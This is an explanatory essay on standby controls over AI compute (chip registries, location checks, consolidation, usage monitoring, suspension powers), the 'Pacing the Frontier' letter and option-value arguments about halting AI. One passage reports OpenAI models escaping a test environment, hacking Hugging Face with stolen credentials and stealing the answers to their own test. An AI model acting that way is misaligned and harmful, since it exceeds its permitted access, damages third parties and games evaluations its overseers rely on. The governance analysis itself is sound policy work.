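# Standby Controls on AI Compute: Neutral Option or Step Toward a Pause?

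## What standby controls on AI compute are

Standby controls on AI compute are measures that leave AI companies free to carry on as before but would help a government enforce a restriction later. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems, supplied mostly by specialized chips in data centers. For example, a government could keep a register of those chips while still letting anyone train models. If it later ordered a company to stop training, it would know where to send the order and could begin to check whether the company obeyed.

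The idea moved from research papers into politics in the summer of 2026. In June, the AI company Anthropic said that developers should establish a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or temporarily pause AI development (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026). In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

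Some of the most detailed designs come from people who want much more than a slowdown. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, team members Barnett and Scher (2025) use "off switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional machinery that could shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. They mainly ask that humanity preserve the option to halt, and they stress that building the switch does not mean using it. The team has also written a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

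### Why governments would start with chips

AI development also needs data, algorithms, skilled people and trained models, and a government could try to control any of these. Most of them are easy to copy and hard to see. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make compute different. It is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in one place and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. It is quantifiable, because anyone with access can count the chips and knows how fast each one runs. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a handful of companies controlling key steps in making the chips.

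The electricity that large numbers of AI chips use is hard to disguise. One NVIDIA H100, the standard unit in this literature, draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a state that hides its chips inside a mountain and runs them on diesel. Ten thousand chips would need roughly one tank truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 would need twenty.

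NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make them.

These properties depend on how AI is currently built and may disappear if that changes. In the 2026 conference version of the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold every year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. They think intelligence services can probably locate data centers of around 10,000 chips, so this method would work for about two years against a capability that needs 100,000 chips today.

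Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, accept the trend but point out that the most capable models will still come from whoever has the most chips, as long as adding chips keeps improving models. Compute controls should therefore remain effective at the frontier for longer than they do against any particular danger. They were never well suited to small specialized models. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts the structure of proteins better than people can, but took about a hundredth as much computation as GPT-4.

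### Five stages of control

The proposals differ in detail, but most of their parts fit into five stages: a registry, location verification, consolidation, visibility into use and legal authority to suspend. The differences are easier to see with a hypothetical company that owns 100,000 H100s. It has 60,000 at one site, 35,000 at a second and 5,000 in rented space at a third, and it is training a new model when the government orders it to stop.

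The treaty assumes that an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in practice, so a training run of C operations on N chips lasts C / (N × 10^15) seconds. A run of 10^26 operations, a scale at which regulators have set thresholds, would take about twelve days on all of the company's chips.

With no controls in place, the government can probably find the two large sites, but the third is so small that it might be missed. Officials deliver the order to the company's headquarters, the company replies that training has ended, and nobody outside the company can verify this.

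A chip registry would draw on mandatory reports from owners and on sales records from manufacturers and distributors. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades 35 measures by readiness, from "high" (no technological hurdle) to "low" (not even a working prototype), and rates the tracking of chip shipments "high". Once the registry was complete, the government would know that the company had 100,000 chips at three addresses. It could serve the order at all three and demand accounts that add up to that total. But the registry would contain only what owners and sellers last reported, and chips may have moved since then. Smugglers have already carried an estimated 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China, according to the treaty proposal.

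Location verification checks whether chips are where the register lists them. An inspector can count chips on site, or a chip can answer a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay in the answer sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025 to combat smuggling, centers on location verification. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated inspections "high" and hardware-based tracking "low". The chips then in use had no tracking firmware, and an owner could decline to install it.

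Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 chips at the rented site do not respond. The government can send a team there the same day. It has reason to hurry, because a thousand H100s can complete a training run of 10^24 operations, roughly the scale of some well-known open models of 2025, in twelve days. The government knows where the 99,000 chips that did respond are, but not what they are doing.

Under consolidation, the company moves the 5,000 chips from the rented space into its second site, keeps ownership of them and uses them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. Barnett and colleagues rate this as "medium" readiness. The government now has two buildings to guard and two power supplies to cut, and it could stop all 100,000 chips within hours. But it could not stop only the training, because the same buildings run the company's products. Cutting the power would also cut off every customer,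 so a government might well hesitate to order it.

Visibility into how compute is used lets officials tell one kind of work from another. Heim and colleagues describe internet traffic as a simple clue, since clusters that serve customers need it constantly, while clusters that train models usually read data stored on site. Inspectors can also measure power and heat, require the operator to declare its workloads, and rerun a sample to check the declarations. Compute allocation disclosures, which are audited reports of how a company divides its chips among research, safety work and customers, would give a coarser picture. Barnett and colleagues rated data-center-level monitoring "high" and monitoring through software or on-chip mechanisms "low".

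In the example, the government might learn that 70,000 chips are training models and 30,000 are serving customers. It could have the training chips stopped, leave the rest running and check again the next morning.

The weak point is the 30,000 chips. The treaty's designers concede that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous, such as research toward its successor. In August 2025 they did not think existing models were capable enough for this to matter much. That judgment now looks outdated, since by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to The Irish Times. Chips that appear to be serving customers may be speeding up development of the next model, so this stage offers less assurance than it did when they described it.

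Legal authority to suspend is the last stage here, though a legislature could grant it first. Until it exists, the government must base a suspension order on whatever general powers it can interpret to cover it, and the company can go to court while the run continues. Two weeks of litigation would give the run enough time to finish 10^26 operations. In 2025, Barnett and Scher listed as an open question whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow, and under which powers. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act belongs to this stage. With clear authority, the order binds the company as soon as it is delivered, and officials may enter the sites and penalize refusal.

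Even a government with all five stages in place cannot control chips in other countries or recall models whose weights are already public. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Where standby ends

MIRI's draft treaty would actively use its registry, consolidation and monitoring rather than keep them on standby. The treaty bans any training run above 10^24 operations and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its code and data beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The upper limit is below the compute used to train models that already existed when MIRI wrote the draft (DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations), so frontier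 training would stop when the treaty took effect.

The chip rules are meant to enforce those limits. Any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments have 120 days to find, list and consolidate all such clusters, and they must update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and approval from the treaty's technical body. Chip use is monitored continuously. If the technical body decides that monitoring cannot give enough assurance, the owner must power the chips off, and inspectors or instruments confirm that they stay off.

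The figure of 16 follows from the arithmetic of training time. The authors call their thresholds guesses that need further study, but the reasoning behind this one is easy to follow in their estimates:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
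| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips would need two years to reach the banned scale. The last column is hard to reconcile with the treaty's text, which requires the whole job to be done in 120 days, while the implementation plan allows two years for the smallest clusters. The paper acknowledges that clusters of under 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

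If a legislature passed the consolidation rule from MIRI's treaty without the training limits, it would have a standby control. The inspectors and buildings could be identical, but the trigger would differ. A trigger is the decision or condition that turns a standby control into an active restriction. The treaty's trigger is its entry into force, whereas a standby law's is a later decision that may never be made.

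The treaty proposal also outlines a gradual path, which begins with the United States and China tracking chips and making limited declarations about them. Even on this slower path, the registry is a standby control, while consolidation enters the negotiations only in the third stage, in the same package as the training ban.

Some rules, such as the power-off rule, would blur the line wherever they appeared. Under that rule, chips shut down when monitoring falls short, whether or not anyone has concluded that AI has become dangerous. If a standby law copied it, a technical failure could cause a shutdown. The approval requirement for moving chips is a milder case. A company that must wait two weeks to move hardware between its own buildings can still train what it likes, but it is slightly less free than before.

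### Halt, pause and pacing

People who argue about these controls often use "halt", "pause" and "slowdown" interchangeably. A halt is an enforced stop to frontier AI development, with or without an end date. A pause is a halt that its supporters mean to be temporary. For example, an open letter in March 2023 asked for a six-month pause, as ITPro reported in *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*.

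The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, reprinted in CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, calls for a prohibition with no fixed term. Its more than 50,000 signatories want the prohibition to last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Barnett and Scher would use a short pause of months or years to set up a moratorium that might last decades. The short pause and the long moratorium would involve much the same chips, inspectors and legal orders, so an observer on the first day could not tell from these which had begun.

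Pacing means deliberately slowing development without necessarily stopping it. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into other firms, Sam Altman, the company's head, said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked only for the ability to brake, not for a stop or a pause. Malo Bourgon of MIRI similarly told Canadian members of parliament that building his organization's off switch "doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development" (testimony on openparliament.ca).

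Pacing requires more precise controls than a halt. To slow the company in the example, a government might let it train on no more than 30,000 of its 100,000 chips, which would stretch a twelve-day run to nearly forty days. Enforcing that cap requires visibility into use, because officials have to know which chips the company is using for training. A government that has only reached the consolidation stage can only leave the power on or cut it. Someone who wants pacing and supports the first three stages to get it would be helping to build controls better suited to a halt.

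Supporters and opponents can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether to adopt the controls, because they differ on three questions. The first is whether the controls make a halt more likely, including a halt that would never have happened without the means to impose it. The second is whom the controls favor, since a company with large sites can mostly stay where it is while a smaller one has to move its chips. The third is what else governments will use the controls for once they know where the chips are and what they are running.

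## The case that the controls only keep a choice open

In May 2025, Barnett and Scher acknowledged that people disagreed on the need for a halt, but argued that it "should be uncontroversial" that humanity ought to be able to stop AI development together if it ever decides to. Both favor an eventual halt, though their claim does not depend on that preference. Someone who thinks a halt would be a mistake in every situation they can foresee may still want governments to be able to order one if something unforeseen happens.

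Barnett and Scher also addressed people who doubt that AI will escape human control, arguing that governments could use the same monitoring and enforcement against terrorism and other threats to national security. This may persuade some sceptics, but the controls would no longer be on standby, because a government that monitors chips to catch terrorists is already using them.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

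Fourteen months later, employees of the leading AI companies took a similar position, a week after an incident at one of them. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, the new GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research system, had broken out of a closed test environment. The company had been testing the models' capabilities, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). Nolan reports that the models found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. There they stole the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its testing.

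Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, Axios reported, so a single company can evidently stop for a while. *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, seeks a way for all companies to slow down together. It says the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could push progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It argues that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing alone, and the tools for slowing everyone do not exist. It asks the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" the most advanced automated AI research.

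The full request has no date or target speed and does not mention chips or data centers, so an employee could sign it and still oppose a chip registry.

The number of signatories rose quickly. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 on July 28. The statement's own page listed 1,171 on July 29, and the software developer Simon Willison reported 1,324 by August 2. A first-day copy of the list by a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories included Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They were still a small part of the workforce. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate based on LinkedIn figures that about 10 percent of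 Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said AI development might someday accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and Altman told reporters that it had helped shape the petition's wording. Anthropic's June statement had already used the word "option", in a line quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

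Several signatories said they did not know whether anyone would ever need the tools. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote "I do not know whether or when it may be necessary" to slow AI down, but he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for doing it. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called having the option "obviously good" because companies might have to change pace together, which he thought would take preparation. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet but still called the option a "no-brainer". Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, described pacing as a heavy-handed measure that the world may never need, and wrote that having the capacity "is not the same as deciding when, or whether, to use it".

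### An ability rather than a policy

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, also signed. Instead of commenting, he linked to his March essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026). He defines capability restraint as "our ability to steer and restrain" AI development when safety requires it, and lists it alongside the abilities to make new levels of AI safe and to judge how risky the next step is. On this definition, a society can have a strong ability to restrain AI development while proceeding at full speed, just as a car on an open road still has brakes, and Carlsmith himself uses the phrase "building the brakes."

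Carlsmith argues for building the means to slow AI development, even if they may never be needed. If there is a realistic scenario in which humanity survives only by slowing down, and we refuse to build the means to do so, then "our plan is to die" in that scenario.

He also gives a rough rule for when not to slow AI development. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. Safe superintelligence might remove most of both dangers, so each year of delay prolongs them. In his simplest model, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of losing control of AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the first few years of a slowdown would easily meet that threshold and that later decades might not.

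Carlsmith's account is more demanding than the brake metaphor suggests, because it requires the ability both to stop development ("red-lighting") and to approve the next step ("green-lighting"). Within one country, a company could show its safety evidence to a regulator that keeps its secrets. This is much harder between rival countries, since the United States would expect any international body with Chinese staff to leak American methods to China. A registry, inspected data centers and a power to suspend work all help with red-lighting, but none provides a trusted way to decide that work may resume. A government that built only these controls would have a much weaker option to restart development than to stop it.

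### Preparing before a crisis

The signatories' most common practical argument is that the tools take longer to build than a crisis would allow. Song wrote that pacing "cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis". Support from Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, makes the argument more persuasive because he expects pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful. He signed because, if governments are going to attempt it anyway, he would rather they research it first.

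Some of the controls may need years of preparation, but others could be set up faster. MIRI's draft treaty allows 120 days for finding and consolidating every large cluster, and the biggest sites are already hard to hide, so a government could probably do much of that work after a crisis had begun. Tracking built into the chips would take longer, because manufacturers would have to add the firmware and owners would have to install it or buy new hardware. Agreements between rival countries are also slow, and even agreements between American companies may need legal preparation. Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent AI developers from coordinating a pause.

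The argument also depends on when the crisis comes. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI urged an immediate start because many experts think an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, is plausible within two years. If it happens that soon, only some chips may have tracking hardware by then, though a partial system may still be better than none. If the danger is ten years away, governments have time to learn more before choosing a design. Early preparation is most valuable if the crisis comes between those dates.

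Some New York state lawmakers concluded that government might be too slow. In a letter of September 3, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they asked the leading developers to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves immediately and let third parties verify it. They did not see this as a replacement for government action. But if legislatures are too slow, the argument for preparing early partly supports letting the companies build the first version.

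### Agreement among people who disagree

Readiness can also attract people who would never agree on a slowdown. The Decoder noted that the signatories disagree with each other, as their comments show. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague David Clyde feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely and wanted safety mechanisms just in case. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". That is probably true of most of them, but Gao and Clyde clearly want something close to a pause.

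Mowshowitz approves of how the organizers handled the drafting. They separated laying the groundwork for intervention from intervening, chose the word "pace" over "pause", and avoided spelling out the worst dangers. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the result played down the danger.

The same vagueness makes the agreement fragile. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed hoping that the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". Luke Drago of Thinking Machines signed despite believing that many proposals for a slowdown put control of AI into a few hands. A bill that moved most chips into a small number of inspected buildings could easily lose the support of both. Because the tools were unspecified, the twelve hundred signatures are good evidence that AI researchers want a plan but weak evidence that they want this one.

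There was less agreement outside the companies from the start. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that disputes the idea of AI improving itself into an all-powerful system, read Anthropic's June request for the option to pause as an attempt to bring about a pause, and titled its reply *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). Other critics suspected the signatories of wanting regulatory capture. O'Callahan (2026), a signatory, rejects that charge in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

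Carlsmith concedes part of the sceptics' point, writing that anyone who thinks it silly to worry about losing control of AI will also think costly efforts to prevent it are silly. They would bear some of the cost of the controls and expect nothing in return, unless other uses such as counterterrorism made up for it. People who put the risk at 2 percent and people who put it at 90 could therefore reasonably agree on readiness. It offers much less to those who put the risk at zero, including some legislators.

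### What governments do without prepared tools

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, makes a case aimed at people who want AI to move fast. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, published in November, Leicht (2026) considers a pause a likely blunder but expects the US government to attempt some kind of slowdown soon, whatever the industry wants. He predicts that if nobody has a clever way to do it ready when officials ask, they will shut down a company or two, ban new models or require all compute to be used for serving customers. The techno-optimist's worst case is a crackdown close to nationalization, and he thinks this is most likely if AI gets so far ahead that officials panic, so pacing might turn out to be good "accelerationist" policy.

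Events earlier in 2026 make the prediction credible. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. Nolan reports that the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were then unavailable to everyone for several weeks, and that officials later made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government used export controls because it had no tool made for the purpose.

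But a chip registry would not have made the June order less severe. The Commerce Department was worried about who could use two finished models, and knowing where every chip is does not help with that. Even for slowing training, the early stages of compute control are blunt, because they cannot separate training from serving customers. Leicht's argument therefore supports being able to see how compute is used, along with carefully written legal powers, much more than it supports registration or consolidation alone. He writes that limits on the compute companies put into development are easy to measure but seem fairly easy to game. He would combine them with safety standards that a model must meet before development continues, and with limits on how much progress a company may make at a time.

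Officials with better tools might also intervene more often. Suppose that without the tools there is a 10 percent chance of a shutdown that sets the industry back a year. With them, officials never order a shutdown, but there is a 30 percent chance that they impose a slowdown that sets the industry back four months. The expected loss is 1.2 months either way, so in this example the industry gains only if the tools make intervention less than three times as likely. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. A prepared government would also keep the power to order a shutdown.

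Leicht's case is probably the most likely to persuade an AI company, but it does not support the claim that the controls are neutral. He recommends preparation because it would change what the government does.

### Neutral compared with what?

In his comment on the letter, Edward Hughes, chief scientist of the AI company Inherent, quoted the historian Melvin Kranzberg, who held that technology is "neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral". Supporters of standby controls can fairly call them neutral in the sense that adopting a registry does not immediately change what any company may train. It is much harder to show that the controls do not change the chance of a slowdown.

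Axios called the race between AI developers a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this may be too pessimistic. He imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. The risk of human extinction is 50 percent if the first country gets there first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the first country expects its rival to race, it has good reason to race too, since winning lowers the risk and gives it more say over the future. If it is confident that its rival is holding back, it may well prefer to hold back too, because racing would raise the risk from 10 percent to 50.

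In this example, the outcome depends on what each country believes about the other. Inspections and location checks give countries better grounds for those beliefs. Two governments that adopted them purely as a precaution might find that they could now safely slow down, and do so without anyone ordering it. Supporters would welcome this, but the controls would have changed the pace of AI before anyone activated them.

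Even asking for the controls may have an effect. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. The public did not always hear the distinction between asking for an option and demanding a slowdown. ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported the day after the letter that the employees had urged the government to slow AI development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace on September 12, less than seven weeks after the letter. New compute controls can hardly have caused this, because there had been almost no time to build any. The Hugging Face breach and the speed of progress could explain both the letter and the endorsement.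 Still, some signatories had hoped the letter would make a slowdown easier to agree on, and it may have done so.

Supporters reasonably reply that doing nothing is not neutral either. Companies keep installing chips, so the later a register starts, the more chips there will be to find. A halt also becomes politically harder as more wealth depends on AI. By Axios's account, roughly 40 percent of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and a record one-third of American wealth is in those same shares. A president who ordered a halt would reduce the savings of a large part of the electorate, and voters will have more to lose the longer the boom lasts.

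Better algorithms also weaken the controls by reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Carlsmith calculates that, at the recent rate of progress, a group with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up with a halted leader in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects progress to slow during a halt because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, though AI that does its own research could speed it up. Governments could tighten their limits as algorithms improve, but only on chips they can find.

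Whether the controls only keep a choice open depends on the baseline. Suppose a government has a 50 percent chance of being able to enforce a halt today, and that in three years the chance will be 20 percent without controls and 50 percent with them. The controls keep the chance at today's level, but they also make an enforceable halt two and a half times as likely as it would be without them. People who fear losing the ability to stop will naturally compare the controls with today, while people who fear a halt will compare them with inaction, and both comparisons are accurate. But supporters who argue that inaction is slowly taking the choice away must also accept that preserving it makes a halt more likely than it would otherwise have been.

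## The option-value argument and where it can fail

If keeping the ability to halt AI development makes a halt more likely, supporters have to show that the ability is worth having anyway. Since the 1970s, economists have studied similar decisions, in which one choice is permanent, the other is not, and nobody yet knows which will turn out better. Option value is the worth of being able to choose later, when more is known.

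### The forest and the factory

The idea entered environmental economics in 1974 through Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and the work of the economist Claude Henry. Henry showed that someone who expects to learn more before a later choice should take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for this result in an experiment with portfolio and investment decisions.

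*Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, describes a government that can either preserve a forest or permanently clear it for farming. Preserving the forest throughout is worth 320 if its ecological services prove valuable and 60 if they do not. Preserving it now and clearing it later is worth 140 in either case.

Suppose the two cases are equally likely. If the government keeps the forest for now but must decide today whether to clear it later, its best choice is to preserve it forever, which is worth 190 on average. If it can wait to decide until it learns which case it is in, it will keep the forest in the good case and clear it in the bad one. That is worth 230 on average, so the option value is 40. This can reverse a decision. If clearing the forest today were worth 200, a government that compared only permanent choices would clear it, but one that also considered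 waiting would keep it for now.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general version. Let P be the future benefit of preserving and D the future benefit of developing, both uncertain today. Then:

option value = average of max(P, D) − max(average of P, average of D)

The first term is what the government gets by choosing after it learns, and the second is what it gets by choosing now. The difference cannot be negative, because a government that chooses later can always ignore what it has learned and do what it would have done today.

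Fisher shows that the model of business investment in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* leads to the same expression. Suppose a company can build a factory now or wait a year to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. The factory costs $1,000, which the company can never recover, and makes one item a year forever. The item sells for $100 now, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the factory is worth $1,100 on average, so building it now earns $100. If the company waits, it will build only if the price rises. That plan is worth about $295 today, so the company should wait even though building now would be profitable.

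Arrow and Fisher called their measure "quasi-option value" because economists already used "option value" for a different quantity, one that depends on people's aversion to risk and can be negative. People still confuse the two terms, so here "option value" always means the kind that comes from learning.

### Buying an option to halt

Financial options have the same structure. Suppose an investor has the right to buy a share for $50 in six months, when the share is equally likely to be worth $60 or $40. The investor will use the right if the share is worth $60, gaining $10, and let it expire if the share is worth $40, gaining nothing. The right is therefore worth $5 on average, and its value can't fall below zero as long as the investor is free to decline it. But an investor who pays more than $5 for it will still lose money on average.

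The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this argument to regulation. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) argued that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size should buy an "option" to prevent it later. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) added that regulators can gain this flexibility by taking precautions as well as by spending money, and that they may never use it. Sunstein calls this approach "act, then learn", in contrast to "wait and learn", and standby controls fit it well.

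The forest keeps its value as long as nobody touches it, but AI companies go on building while the government prepares. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that society can scale up but never back down, and find that restraint today provides "the option value of halting tomorrow". A standby control involves no restraint today. It preserves a choice only about steps that companies have not yet taken, so it is worth nothing if they take the dangerous step before anyone recognizes the danger.

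The value of a power to halt also depends on how much officials will learn before they decide whether to use it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a halt is warranted. A warranted halt saves 100 units of whatever society values, and an unwarranted one loses 20. If officials will find out which case they are in before deciding, they will halt only when it helps, and a perfectly reliable power to halt is worth 10 units on average. If they will never know more than they do today, a halt gains 10 units and loses 18 on average, so their best choice is never to order one, and the power is worth nothing.

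### When someone else holds the option

The power to halt was worth at least zero in both cases because the officials wanted what society wanted and could decline to use it. An investor with a share option is in an even better position, because the investor alone decides, bears the result and can check the price first. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how businesses adopt AI, cites a warning by Adner and Levinthal that not every sequence of decisions is a real option. A real option requires a credible right, a limited downside and a meaningful decision still to make. The public can be sure that an option to halt AI is never worth less than zero only if the public in effect makes the decision, judges well and is not changed by having the option.

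Officials decide whether to order a halt, and their interests can make them too quick or too slow to do so. With the same figures, the public gains from a halt when the chance that it is warranted is above one in six. Officials who expect blame for a disaster, but little blame for lost growth, might count only 5 of the 20 units lost in a mistaken halt. They would order a halt at a 5 percent chance, and the public would lose 14 units on average. Officials who fear a stock market crash before an election might count the loss as 60, and they would not act until the chance passed 37.5 percent. The power to order a halt is therefore dangerous with the first group and nearly useless with the second, and an election can transfer it from one to the other.

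Koh and Sanguanmoo model a regulator overseeing a company whose interests differ from society's. The regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology may advance in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. Among rules with that guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would have reason to keep following without binding itself in advance. The result supports pacing, but it assumes that the regulator wants what society wants, and they leave the question of who should set the limits to democratic debate.

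The case for caution depends partly on where the evidence comes from. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the case for caution can disappear if only an irreversible commitment produces the information. Charlier's example is the release of genetically modified organisms. AI is probably somewhere in between, because researchers learn some things by studying existing models and other things only by building stronger ones.

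This favors standby controls over an immediate halt, because companies keep building and everyone keeps learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, since later systems had not caused significant harm and building them taught people a great deal. They wrote that in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but the point about learning still holds. A government that had adopted standby controls in 2023 could have learned the same things. However, in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model the company always knows at least as much as the regulator, which is realistic. Officials with the power to stop a training run may therefore be the last to learn of a reason to stop it.

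The hardest requirement to meet is that holding the option not change anyone's behavior. A small investor's share option does not affect the share price, but a standby control creates an agency with a budget and staff, and it may make a halt seem more ordinary to the officials who could order one. Companies might also take more risks because they trust the government to stop them in time, or train faster to finish before it does.

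### The net value of a standby control

All of these considerations can go into one formula for the net value of a standby control, compared with not having it:

net value = q(e − e0)B − C − (1 − q)mL − rR − E

The values below are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them, and they show only how the parts of the argument fit together.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a halt is warranted | 0.1 |
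| e | Chance of achieving a warranted halt with the control | 0.5 |
| e0 | Chance of achieving one without it | 0.1 |
| B | Loss that a warranted halt avoids, after subtracting the halt's own cost | 100 |
| C | Cost of building and maintaining the control | 0.5 |
| m | Added chance of a halt when none is warranted | 0.05 or 0.15 |
| L | Cost of an unwarranted halt | 20 |
| r | Chance of repurposing | 0.1 |
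| R | Cost of repurposing | 10 |
| E | Cost of entrenchment | 0.5 |

The benefit is 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4. Building the control costs 0.5, repurposing costs 1 on average, and entrenchment costs 0.5, which leaves 2. If m is 0.05, unwarranted halts cost another 0.9 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.9, and the control's net value is 1.1. If m is 0.15, they cost 2.7, and the net value is −0.7. The net value is zero near m = 0.11.

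A supporter and an opponent could therefore reach opposite conclusions only because one thinks the control adds a 5 percent chance of a mistaken halt and the other thinks it adds 15 percent. How governments used earlier emergency powers is some evidence about m. Controls that officials later used for other purposes provide evidence about r and R, and the effects of past rules on large and small companies provide evidence about E.

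B depends on what people do with the time a halt gives them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this with figures based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its scenario, safety research has to make the most advanced model about 57 times less dangerous to keep the risk of catastrophe near 1 percent a month. That takes at least 17 months, even with all compute devoted to safety research. A rival might catch up if development takes more than 30 months. If safety research were half as productive, it would need 34 months, and no rule could keep both the risk and the delay within their limits. A halt would then mostly postpone the danger, and B would be much smaller.

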